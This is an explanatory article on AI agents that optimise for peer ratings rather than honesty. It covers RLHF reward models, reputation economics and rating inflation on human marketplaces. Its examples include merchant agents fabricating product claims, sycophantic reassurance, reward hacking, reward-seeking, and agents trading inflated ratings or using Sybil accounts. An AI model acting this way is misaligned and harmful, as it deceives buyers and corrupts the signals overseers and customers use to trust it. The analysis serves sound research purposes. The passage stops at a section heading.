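# Agents that optimise for peer ratings rather than honest conduct

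## What it means for an agent to be judged by those it deals with

A peer rating is a score that one party (the rater) gives another (the ratee) after dealing with them. Sometimes both sides rate each other, as hosts and guests do on home-rental sites. Online marketplaces have relied on peer ratings since the 1990s. The ratings now also matter for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that sell, book, negotiate or write code with little supervision. Developers use ratings to train these agents, and customers use them to decide which ones to hire. In both cases the agent gains by scoring well, which usually but not always requires behaving well.

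An AI merchant might sell children's pyjamas on a shopping site, where it writes its own listing, answers questions and takes orders. A buyer can judge whether the merchant was polite, whether the listing was appealing and whether the parcel came on time, but not whether the cotton was organic, even after months of washing the pyjamas. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace with this problem. Each product has a fixed set of true attributes. The merchant sees some of them, along with its rivals' listings, and writes a list of advertised attributes. Any advertised attribute that the product lacks counts as a fabrication. Buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes, so a fabrication immediately makes the listing more attractive. The simulator stores the full list of true attributes, but the platform that runs the market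 sees only complaints, some from misled buyers and some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.

### Training and selection

Ratings can change the merchants that buyers encounter on the site in two ways. In training, a developer uses the ratings to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so the merchant answers the same request differently. In selection, the parameters stay the same, but buyers go to the highly rated merchant, its owner launches more copies of it, and merchants with poor ratings lose work or close.

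Selection can transform a market even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose merchants that embellish their listings and merchants that do not start with equal shares of the trade, and no merchant ever changes its listings. If the embellishers' sales grow 10% faster each month, they will have about nine tenths of the trade after two years.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of hazards that arise when many AI systems interact, compares gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters during training, to the development of one organism. Developers, consumers and regulators also choose which models to use, ban or copy, and the survey compares these choices to the forces that decide whether the organism survives and reproduces. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) had earlier used "fitness" to mean how much an AI system spreads. It noted that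 usefulness helps a product spread, and warned that current training could also encourage models to tell users what they want to hear.

A more exact picture of selection comes from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which models 512 users who each run an AI assistant. From time to time a user looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's choice of model and general instructions. The probability of copying is

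$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\text{peer's payoff} - \text{own payoff})}}$$

where β sets how strongly success matters. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a peer who is two points ahead 88% of the time. Payoffs in that model come from games. If they came from sales, and sales depended on stars, the same rule would describe sellers copying whichever merchant buyers rate best.

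The same signal can be used both to select agents and to train them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They proposed using the model's average score to test new chatbots before release, and they also used its score as a reward in training.

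How a bad habit can be corrected depends on whether it came from training or selection. A habit learned in training is stored in the model's parameters, so it persists even in markets where nobody rates anything. If the habit came from selection, changing who gets the orders may be enough. A bad rating by itself teaches the merchant little because, as Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity*, an agent's parameters normally stay frozen while it is in use. Its owner can, however, replace the model, the instructions or the memory without changing the agent's name. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace are an intermediate case, because they see their own star rating and can react to it. The reaction lasts only as long as the relevant text stays in the model's context, unless someone saves the lesson.

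### How training on ratings works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

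The reward model exists because training needs far more scores than people can supply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that people give inconsistent numbers when they score answers one at a time, so developers show them two answers and ask which is better. If a person preferred answer *y* to answer *y′* for the request *x*, training adjusts the reward model *r* to make the following quantity small:

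$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

σ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the person prefers *y*. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If *y* scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so training raises the score of the option the person chose relative to the other. Whether a statement is true affects the loss only through that choice. If people comparing two pyjama listings prefer the one that promises organic cotton, and cannot check the promise, the reward model learns to score such promises higher.

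Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimise it too strongly. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the model can change to raise its score, but it does not make the score more accurate.

The raters in ordinary RLHF are paid annotators who follow written guidelines. They have bought nothing from the model and will never deal with it again, so their scores are peer ratings only in a loose sense. The Love reactions that Han and colleagues used are closer to peer ratings, since the chatbot's own users gave them.

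A rater can also be an AI model. A model rater, or LLM judge, scores the output or conduct of another system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10; it picks the better of two answers; or it compares an answer with a supplied reference answer. Only the last format gives the judge an outside standard, and for the pyjamas someone would first have to obtain the cotton's certificate. Model raters are often general-purpose language models working from written instructions, whereas a reward model is trained specifically to predict human ratings. Developers can use either as a source of reward. A buyer may also have an AI agent choose the pyjamas and write the review, and the agent is then both the merchant's customer and a model rater.

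### From ratings to a reputation score

A marketplace condenses past ratings into a reputation score, which others use to decide whom to deal with. The simplest such score is an average star rating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it. A merchant with 5.0 stars from three buyers has a slightly higher level but far less maturity than one with 4.8 stars from three thousand. In their model, a rise in either quantity increases an agent's business or leaves it unchanged.

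Hu and colleagues describe the result as a loop in which others rate an agent's conduct, the ratings add up to a reputation that makes the agent credible, and its credibility brings new tasks on which it is rated again. The score informs strangers and also works as a sanction, because an Uber driver whose rating falls below a threshold may lose access to the platform. Such loops already exist for AI agents. *AgentValve* (2026) describes public registries, live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, where agents post feedback on one another.

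How much such a score reveals about honesty depends on what raters can detect. In the marketplace of Yang and colleagues, reputation recovers a little each round and falls when complaints trigger a penalty. Let *H* be the harm from fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out random noise, the complaint rate is

$$D = p_{\text{det}}\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H) = p_{\text{false}} + (p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}})\,H$$

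where $p_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains and $p_{\text{false}}$ the chance that a satisfied one does. Suppose these are 30% and 5%. An honest merchant then draws complaints from 5% of buyers, and a merchant with *H* = 0.4 from 15%, a gap that a platform can use. But if misled buyers never discover the lie, they complain no more often than satisfied ones, the bracket is zero, and complaints carry no information about fabrication. If a false promise leaves buyers happier than the plain truth would have, the bracket turns negative and the liar collects fewer complaints than the honest seller. Yang and colleagues build in a further difficulty: buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so $p_{\text{det}}$ falls as reputation rises.

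### Where ratings and honest conduct part

Honest conduct means telling the truth and doing the work as promised, whether or not the rater can tell. This definition deliberately leaves out ratings so that we can ask how well they track honest conduct. Any practical measure is narrower. For instance, the fabrication count used by Yang and colleagues doesn't include a merchant's guess about an attribute if the guess happens to be right, though few people would call it honest. Honest conduct can also lower a merchant's rating, as when it admits that the pyjamas run small and a disappointed parent gives it fewer stars.

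A merchant can raise its rating by pleasing raters without improving its conduct. Suppose a parent asks whether a pair of pyjamas will suit a child with eczema. The merchant does not know, but warmly replies that they are ideal and receives five stars. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling raters what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. The parent's rating is sincere, but the parent would probably change it after learning that the merchant did not know.

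Raters and ratees can also coordinate. The merchant and its cloth supplier, another AI agent, give each other five stars after every order, including the late ones. Both gain business, and readers learn nothing from the scores. This rating collusion needs no explicit agreement, since each side may find that giving high ratings brings high ratings in return. A single party can also rate itself through Sybil identities, many accounts that it runs and presents as independent raters. When such practices spread, they cause rating inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality, which researchers have documented on human platforms.

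Finally, an agent can exploit a weakness in how the rater scores. Suppose a shopping agent tends to favour longer listings. A merchant adds fifteen lines of accurate but useless detail about thread and buttons, and moves to the top of the results. The fault lies in the shopping agent's rating procedure, since the agent has not lied and the merchant has made no false claim. When this happens in training, it is a form of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward in ways the designers did not want.

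The three overlap, since flattery also works on a human weakness. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Better information would help the parent, but it would do nothing about the supplier, who already knows that the order was late.

None of this requires the merchant to want high ratings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Either can occur without the other. One merchant may write "organic" out of a narrow habit, because listings with that word scored well in training. Another may work out what buyers reward and stay honest for as long as it expects them to check. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, different motives can produce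 behaviour that training favours, and a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Saying that an agent optimises for ratings therefore primarily describes which conduct is rewarded, and claims about its motives need separate evidence.

### Why anyone relies on ratings

The alternative is to check the facts, but often nobody can. Yang and colleagues call attributes such as "organic" credence properties, for which the seller holds the only record. Where checking is possible, it may be expensive. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, a proposal for markets in AI software work, note that verification ranges from light automated tests to costly expert review. Agents may also act too fast to be checked. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual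 Agent Economies*, expect agents to make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise in real time. They suggest that a marketplace could issue signed digital credentials, which a seller's agent would show to later buyers as a track record. Such a credential proves that the marketplace recorded a successful sale, but not that the cotton sold was organic.

Ratings also contain information that an overseer would otherwise miss. The buyer knows whether the parcel arrived, whether the sizes matched the chart and whether the merchant paid the promised refund. An inspector reading a sample of listings would learn none of this. Han and colleagues similarly argue against relying on annotators alone, because annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. People also recognise qualities such as tone but struggle to write them down as rules, so a preference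 may be the only measurement available. The practical question is therefore usually which parts of an agent's conduct ratings can be trusted to cover, rather than whether to use them at all.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the evidence on whether agents' ratings match their conduct is indirect. Formal models derive results from stated assumptions, so they can show that a gap is possible and which conditions widen it, but not how common it is. Data from human marketplaces cover real trades with real money at stake, but the traders were people, who, unlike some AI agents, remember a bad review and cannot copy themselves.

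Training experiments provide the best evidence about cause because they can compare versions of one model that differ only in their reward. However, the raters are often annotators or reward models rather than trading partners. When the rater is a model, experimenters can change one feature of a text while keeping its quality fixed, then measure the change in score. This can reveal a weakness in the rater, but it doesn't show that an agent would find it. In other experiments, models score one another and researchers look for inflated scores. What those results show depends heavily on whether the instructions hinted at the benefits of scoring generously.

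In a simulated market, the experimenter knows the truth about every product and so can measure honesty exactly. The weakness of simulations is realism. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes how hard it is to make one faithful enough to predict real behaviour and still simple enough to analyse. Records from AI systems in use are realistic but seldom include an independent account of what the agent did. Researchers can also test whether a different rating scheme would produce more honest reports. One family of schemes, peer prediction, rewards raters according to how well their reports predict those of other raters, without needing to know the truth. Such tests can show whether a scheme works on the raters and tasks in the trial, but not how well it would work against agents that have had time to learn its rules.

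## What theory predicts when ratings become the goal

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When merchants ignore their star ratings, the ratings may track honesty fairly well, because careful sellers also tend to answer politely and ship on time. Once ratings determine who gets the orders, merchants have a reason to work on politeness alone, and the correlation may disappear. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much damage this does, or whether buyers would be better off without ratings. Answering those questions requires a model of what the merchant can do and what its raters can see.

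### Rewarding only the work that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam.

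In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer sees noisy measures of only some of them. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. In simplified notation, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - k\,B_2}{1+\rho}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The term ρ grows with the noise in the measure and with the worker's dislike of risk. Take $B_1 = 3$, $B_2 = 5$ and no noise. If *k* is 0, the best bonus is 3. If *k* is 0.4, it falls to 1. If *k* is 0.8, it is −1, so the employer would do best to penalise good scores. A worker who can lower the score at no cost would simply do so to escape the penalty, which is why the best bonus can be zero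 even when the measure is perfectly accurate. When the two kinds of work support each other, *k* is negative and the best bonus rises.

Their starkest result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with none of these is worth nothing to the owner. An hour of either kind of work tires the builder equally. Any bonus for punctuality therefore leads the builder to spend every hour on finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. Without the bonus, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are split and follows the owner's wishes. A fixed fee is therefore best, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

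This proof assumes the builder is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus. A language model that already follows instructions arguably meets that condition, since it answers questions whether or not anyone rates the answers. But a fixed reward may not be available to a merchant agent whose owner will shut it down unless it wins orders.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing how work is divided instead of changing the bonus. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. In the pyjama shop, one agent could handle delivery and be judged by its star ratings, while a second agent, which buyers don't rate, writes the product claims. The second would still need instructions and occasional checks to keep its claims accurate.

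Some effort raises a worker's measured performance without benefiting the employer. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed students the answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. They note that when such manipulation wastes resources, the best bonus balances the waste against the genuine work the bonus also encourages.

### When more weight on ratings helps

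As an illustration of that balance, suppose an agent chooses an amount *h* of honest effort, such as checking facts, and an amount *f* of pleasing effort, such as flattery and reassurance. Its rating is $h + bf$, where *b* measures how strongly pleasing moves raters compared with honest effort. The two efforts together cost it $(h^2+f^2)/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the rating carries weight *w*, the agent maximises

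$$w(h+bf) - \frac{h^2+f^2}{2}$$

A little more honest effort adds *w* per unit to the agent's reward and *h* per unit to its cost, so the agent stops at $h = w$. By the same reasoning, $f = bw$. Let the true value to the buyer be $h - df$, where *d* is the harm from a unit of pleasing. Then

$$\text{value} = w - d\,b\,w = w(1-db)$$

Putting more weight on ratings helps buyers when *db* is below 1 and harms them when *db* is above 1. The table sets *d* at 0.8 and compares raters who respond weakly to pleasing with raters who respond strongly.

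| Response to pleasing (*b*) | Weight (*w*) | Honest effort | Pleasing effort | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | −1.2 |

Doubling the weight doubles the rating in both cases, but it doubles the benefit in one and the harm in the other. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell which case applies, and might prefer the harmful one because its ratings are four times as high. Confirming that the agent is putting in more honest effort would not help, because it does so in the harmful case too.

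The cost term roughly corresponds to the RLHF penalty that grows as a model drifts from its starting point. On that reading, *h* and *f* are how far training has moved the model in each direction, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger *w*. In the simple version, extra weight either always helps or always harms. If harm instead grows with the square of pleasing effort, because a few compliments do little damage but many mislead, value becomes $w - db^2w^2$. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.25, value peaks at 1 when *w* = 2 and falls back to zero at *w* = 4. Moderate training on ratings would then help, and heavier training would undo the gain.

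Selection leads to the same threshold even if no agent adjusts its effort. Suppose honesty and pleasing manner vary independently across agents, following bell curves of the same width. With *b* = 2, an agent whose rating is 5 points above average is on average 1 point more honest and 2 points more pleasing. With *d* = 0.8, its customers are 0.6 points worse off than those of an average agent, as in the third row of the table.

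So far, pleasing has taken nothing away from honesty. Often it does. When a parent asks whether pyjamas will suit a child with eczema, the merchant can admit that it does not know or promise that they will, but it can't do both. Suppose *h* and *f* must add up to 2, with the same costs as before. The agent then chooses

$$h = 1+\frac{w(1-b)}{2}, \qquad f = 1-\frac{w(1-b)}{2}$$

as long as neither falls below zero. Extra weight now moves effort towards whichever kind raters reward more. It helps buyers when *b* is below 1 and harms them when *b* is above 1, even if the pleasing itself is harmless, because flattery displaces work. With *b* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.2, raising *w* from 1 to 2 lifts value from 0.7 to 1.4 when the efforts are separate, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 when they share a budget. A shared budget can also make ratings safer. If pleasing is very harmful but raters barely reward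 it, extra weight draws effort away from it.

Theory does not determine the values of *b* or *d*. Experiments on raters can estimate *b*, but the harm, *d*, is harder to measure because it often falls on buyers who never learn of it.

### Traded ratings

The raters in that model score sincerely. When two agents rate each other, as the pyjama merchant and its cloth supplier do, they can also trade good scores. Suppose that an agent loses *c* by giving an inflated score, perhaps because the platform sometimes penalises false ratings, and gains *g*, which is more than *c*, by receiving one. In a single deal, each agent does best to score honestly whatever the other does, so neither inflates. This is the prisoner's dilemma, except that "cooperation" between the two agents harms everyone who relies on the scores.

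Repeated dealings change the calculation. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each agent puts on the next deal relative to the current one, including the chance that there will be a next deal. Each agent inflates until the other fails to, and then never inflates again. Continuing is worth $g-c$ per deal, or $(g-c)/(1-\delta)$ in total. An agent that breaks off receives *g* once and nothing afterwards. Mutual inflation can therefore last when

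$$\frac{g-c}{1-\delta} \ge g, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{c}{g}$$

If giving an inflated score lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and receiving one raises it by 4, a weight of 0.25 is enough. If heavier penalties raise the loss to 3, the agents need a weight of 0.75. Even then, inflation is possible but not certain, because two agents that always score honestly are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by inflating alone.

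In a one-off deal δ is zero, so the trade fails. It also fails if both agents know which deal will be their last. Neither will inflate the other's rating in that deal, so neither has anything to lose by scoring honestly in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

Anonymity undermines the trade in ratings because agents can't retaliate against a score they can't trace. Suppose that the merchant can trace an honest score back to the supplier with probability *q*. For the trade to last, the weight that agents give the next deal relative to this one must be at least $c/(c+q(g-c))$. In the example with *c* = 1 and *g* = 4, this threshold rises from 0.25 when *q* is 1 to 0.77 when *q* is 0.1. When *q* is zero, it reaches 1, so the trade cannot last between agents that care even slightly less about the next deal than about this one. An agent that keeps no memory of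 its partners can't retaliate either. A public registry of who gave which score helps sustain the trade, because it makes every refusal to inflate visible.

Useful cooperation has the same limits. The file-sharing system BitTorrent uses tit-for-tat to punish users who take without giving. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that tit-for-tat depends on the same users meeting repeatedly, which large networks cannot guarantee.

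### Ratings from invented partners

An agent that lacks a willing partner can open a second account and exchange ratings with itself. Post, Shah and Mislove attribute much of the fraud on online marketplaces to the fact that accounts are often free to open, which lets sellers create Sybil identities or replace an identity that has a bad reputation. An agent that controls both accounts needn't fear that its partner will stop inflating ratings, so the condition on δ no longer matters.

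*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examined whether a better scoring formula could solve this. It represented a market as a graph, with accounts as points and past dealings or ratings as links between them. A reputation rule turns the graph into scores. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if the scores don't change when accounts swap labels, so only an account's position in the graph counts. Averaging all of a merchant's stars is symmetric, because a star counts the same whichever account gives it. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is safe from Sybil identities, except for useless rules such as giving everyone the same score.

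If a reputation rule is symmetric, meaning that scores depend on the pattern of ratings and not on account labels, an attacker can use fake accounts to tie with the most trusted merchant in a market. The attacker opens a new account to copy each of the other accounts. The copies rate one another and the attacker exactly as the originals do, and the attacker rates each copy the same as its original. The graph of ratings then has two identical halves, joined at the attacker's original account. Swapping the halves changes only the labels, so the rule must give each copy the same score as its original, including the copy of the most trusted merchant.

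The theorem assumes that accounts take no money or effort to create and that the rule uses only the graph. A platform can charge for accounts, or require each new user to perform a computation or solve a CAPTCHA, although Traupman notes that the burden must not drive away honest users. CAPTCHAs are designed to keep programs out, so they are poorly suited to a market for AI agents.

The theorem does not apply to asymmetric rules, which measure trust from a particular account, such as the buyer's own or one the operator already trusts. Suppose a buyer's agent calculates how much trust can flow to a merchant along chains of past dealings, where each link carries no more than the business done across it. If the links from honest traders to the merchant carry 5 units in total, the merchant scores at most 5. Its Sybils can praise one another, but none can score above 5 either, because any trust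 that reaches them must pass through the same links. Bazaar, a marketplace system built by Post and colleagues, uses a maximum-flow rule of this kind. However, a merchant with no chain of dealings to the buyer scores zero, even if it is honest.

Stannat and colleagues identify a further weakness in maximum flow, which is that an attacker can profit from many Sybils at once. A hundred Sybils can each score 5, and if a score of 5 is enough to obtain work from others, the attacker can collect a hundred times. Maximum flow still passes Cheng and Friedman's two tests, because no Sybil scores higher than the attacker did and none overtakes an account that previously ranked above the attacker. Stannat and colleagues therefore measure the ratio of what all the attacker's accounts gain to the honest work the attacker put in. Under maximum flow, this ratio can grow without limit.

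An earlier theorem by Seuken and Parkes seemed to show that personalised rules must also allow unlimited gains if they meet three reasonable requirements. Stannat and colleagues found that the result fails once cost and profit are defined exactly, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The revised theory includes new impossibility results under stronger requirements, along with conditions that give protection. Even so, a rule that discounts doubtful dealings heavily enough to stop Sybils may also fail to reward real contributions.

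### When reputation keeps sellers honest

Despite these problems, reputation can discipline sellers without courts or inspectors. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) showed that a seller keeps its promises only if it would lose more in future profit by cheating than it would gain today. This generally requires a price above the competitive level, since a seller that earns nothing extra on later sales has no profit to lose when its buyers leave.

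In a simplified version, a merchant makes one sale per period and earns a premium *m* on each. Cheating saves it *s*, and with probability *p* the cheating comes to light and ends all future sales. Honesty pays when

$$p\,\frac{\delta m}{1-\delta} \ge s$$

Suppose that using ordinary cotton instead of organic saves 6 dollars a pair. If buyers always find out and δ is 0.9, a premium of 67 cents keeps the merchant honest. If δ is 0.5, the premium must be 6 dollars. If δ is 0.9 but buyers discover only one deception in twenty, it must exceed 13 dollars. If buyers never find out, no premium is large enough.

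Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that the premium also compensates sellers for the cost of building a reputation. Klein and Leffler add that advertising can be a sign of reliability. The money is well spent only if the seller stays in business, so a seller that has advertised has more to lose by cheating.

In *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983), high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied, even though buyers can misjudge a product after using it. The argument requires bad products to disappoint more buyers than good ones do. This may not hold for false claims of organic cotton, since the misled buyers are often just as satisfied. According to *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), reputation also rewards good quality only after a lag, so sellers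 who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than fully informed buyers would get.

For ratings to keep a seller honest, the seller must also keep its name. *Attacks and Defences*, a textbook chapter, describes a trader who earns an excellent score through many small, honest deals, cheats on one very large deal, and returns under a new name. The score was accurate about the small deals, but on the large one the possible gain from cheating, *s*, far exceeded the future profit at stake.

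A high δ therefore has two opposite effects. It gives a merchant a reason to deal honestly to protect its reputation, but it also lets the merchant and its supplier keep trading inflated scores. A platform can preserve the first effect and weaken the second by giving merchants permanent identities while hiding from them who gave each score. Buyers can still punish a dishonest merchant, but the merchant can't tell which partner refused to inflate its score.

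Economists have begun to extend this work to AI agents with unknown goals and abilities. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes peer scoring as one of its applications. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) draws on the enforced norms that human societies use against conduct that benefits one party but harms the group. Its example is marketing agents that may post misleading content as they compete for engagement on social media.

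In *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché (2026) conjecture that agents trained together could steer one another's training by choosing whom to help or hurt. They call the idea "conceptual and speculative".

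## How ratings rose on online marketplaces

The median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and even a seller at the tenth percentile has 98%. In Chicago in early 2017, passengers gave five stars to nearly 90% of UberX trips. Nobody knows what the right distribution would be, so it is hard to tell whether these scores are too high or most sellers deserve them. A change over time is easier to interpret. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) used data spanning more than ten years from five online marketplaces and found that average ratings had risen substantially on all of them.

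Most of the evidence in *Reputation Inflation* comes from a labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer scores the worker from one to five stars on six criteria, including skill, communication and keeping to the schedule, and the platform combines these into one score. According to the paper's December 2020 draft, the average rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with nearly half of the increase in 2007 alone. The share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Scores of three stars or fewer, once common, almost disappeared.

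The other four marketplaces were a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer. Ratings there rose by a few tenths of a star. All five platforms prevent users from basing their rating on the one they receive, so tit-for-tat rating can't explain the trend. In the main labour market, for example, both sides have 14 days to rate each other, and the platform publishes the two ratings together.

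### Happier customers or lower standards

Ratings might rise because customers are happier, for example because workers gain experience, search tools improve and bad sellers leave. They might also rise because customers give more stars for the same experience, which is rating inflation. Ruling out every possible improvement would be impractical, so Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of the same employers' satisfaction that the employers had less reason to inflate.

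For one such measure, the platform began asking employers in April 2013 whether they would hire the worker again, and told them that neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave a public score of three stars or below. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody praised a worker privately while giving a bad public score.

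In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. By the end, the two had moved 3.5 percentage points apart relative to their starting levels. This is good evidence that standards for public scores were falling, but it covers only a short period, long after the steepest rise.

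Written comments cover the platform's whole history. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict an employer's stars from the words of the comment, using only reviews from the earliest quarter. The model thus learned how many stars a given comment went with at that time. Average scores rose from 3.96 in early 2006 to 4.86 in early 2016, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the 2016 comments. The share of the rise that the comments do not account for is

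$$\frac{4.86-4.25}{4.86-3.96} \approx 68\%$$

The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* contains two further estimates. One repeats the exercise with a larger set of reviews from later years. The other compares the star ratings given with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015, without using prediction. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the 0.21-star rise between those years. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. An earlier paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), gave a lower figure.

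| Version | Method | Share of the rise due to lower standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Prediction from comments | at least 35–45% |
| 2019 | Prediction, trained on 1,492 early reviews | 67.7% |
| 2019 | Prediction, trained on 10,555 later reviews | 56.6% |
| 2019 | Identical sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 52.3% |

The abstract of the 2022 journal article attributes "much of" the increase to inflation, without a percentage.

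Filippas and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because written praise can inflate too. One employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development!" But the method can also overestimate how far standards fell, because it assumes that each level of satisfaction has its own wording. If both pleased and delighted employers write "good job", and more of them are delighted in 2015, the stars given with that phrase will rise even though nobody has lowered their standards. It is therefore risky to treat 68% as a minimum. Still, this problem is unlikely to explain the whole star added to "terrible", and the private scores don't depend on wording. Ratings also rose among both new and experienced employers and workers, so a change in who uses the platform is unlikely to explain the rise. Lower standards probably account for about half of the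 rise or more.

### Why honest raters stop being honest

Raters' dislike of giving bad scores could alone explain why ratings are high, but not why they rose. Filippas and colleagues therefore built a model in which the harm a bad score does depends on how other raters behave.

In the model, a worker does a job with a good or bad result, and high-quality workers get good results more often. The employer then gives a good or bad score. The next employer sees that score, estimates how likely the worker is to be high-quality, and pays accordingly. A bad score therefore lowers the worker's next wage by Δw.

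Part of that loss comes back to the employer who gave the score. The employer may feel guilty, receive an angry message, or find the worker unwilling to help later. Let *c* be the fraction of the loss that the employer feels, which varies from person to person, and let *b* be the satisfaction of telling the truth. After a bad job, the employer gives a good score anyway if

$$c\,\Delta w \ge b$$

After a good job there is no reason to lie, so all the errors push scores upwards.

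The wage loss depends on *p*, the fraction of employers who report bad work honestly:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k-pk^2}$$

Here θ is the share of high-quality workers, $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the success rates of high- and low-quality workers, and *k* is the share of jobs that turn out badly. Suppose half the workers are high-quality and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. Half the jobs then go badly. If a successful job is worth 1 and every employer is honest, a bad score costs the worker 0.36 in wages. If *b* is 0.1 and *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 72% of employers would rather hide bad work than report it at that wage loss.

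As employers begin to give false good scores, those scores become weaker evidence of quality, and the pay gap between workers with good and bad scores narrows. The market settles when 43% of employers are still honest. By then, good scores have risen from 50% to 78% of the total, although the quality of the work hasn't changed. The chance that a worker with a good score is high-quality has fallen from 80% to 58%. A bad score is still as strong a sign of low quality as before, because nobody gives one falsely.

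In each round, only the employers who have just received bad work choose whether to report it, so dishonesty spreads quickly at first and then levels off. Ratings in the labour market followed the same pattern. If *b* is close to zero and every employer feels some of the worker's loss, no one reports bad work. Filippas and colleagues consider this the likely outcome for strategic and self-interested employers.

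They also describe a spiral in which each rise in the average makes a given number of stars more damaging, so raters avoid it and push the average higher still. The basic model does not produce this spiral. It has only two possible scores, and dishonesty makes a bad score less damaging, which slows the process. A spiral requires a scale with more steps, where the meaning of the middle scores can shift. Four stars was above average in early 2007, but by 2016 it put a worker behind the 85% who had five. An employer who wanted to say "fairly good" without flattering anyone would have had to give more stars in 2016 than in 2007.

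### When private scores became public

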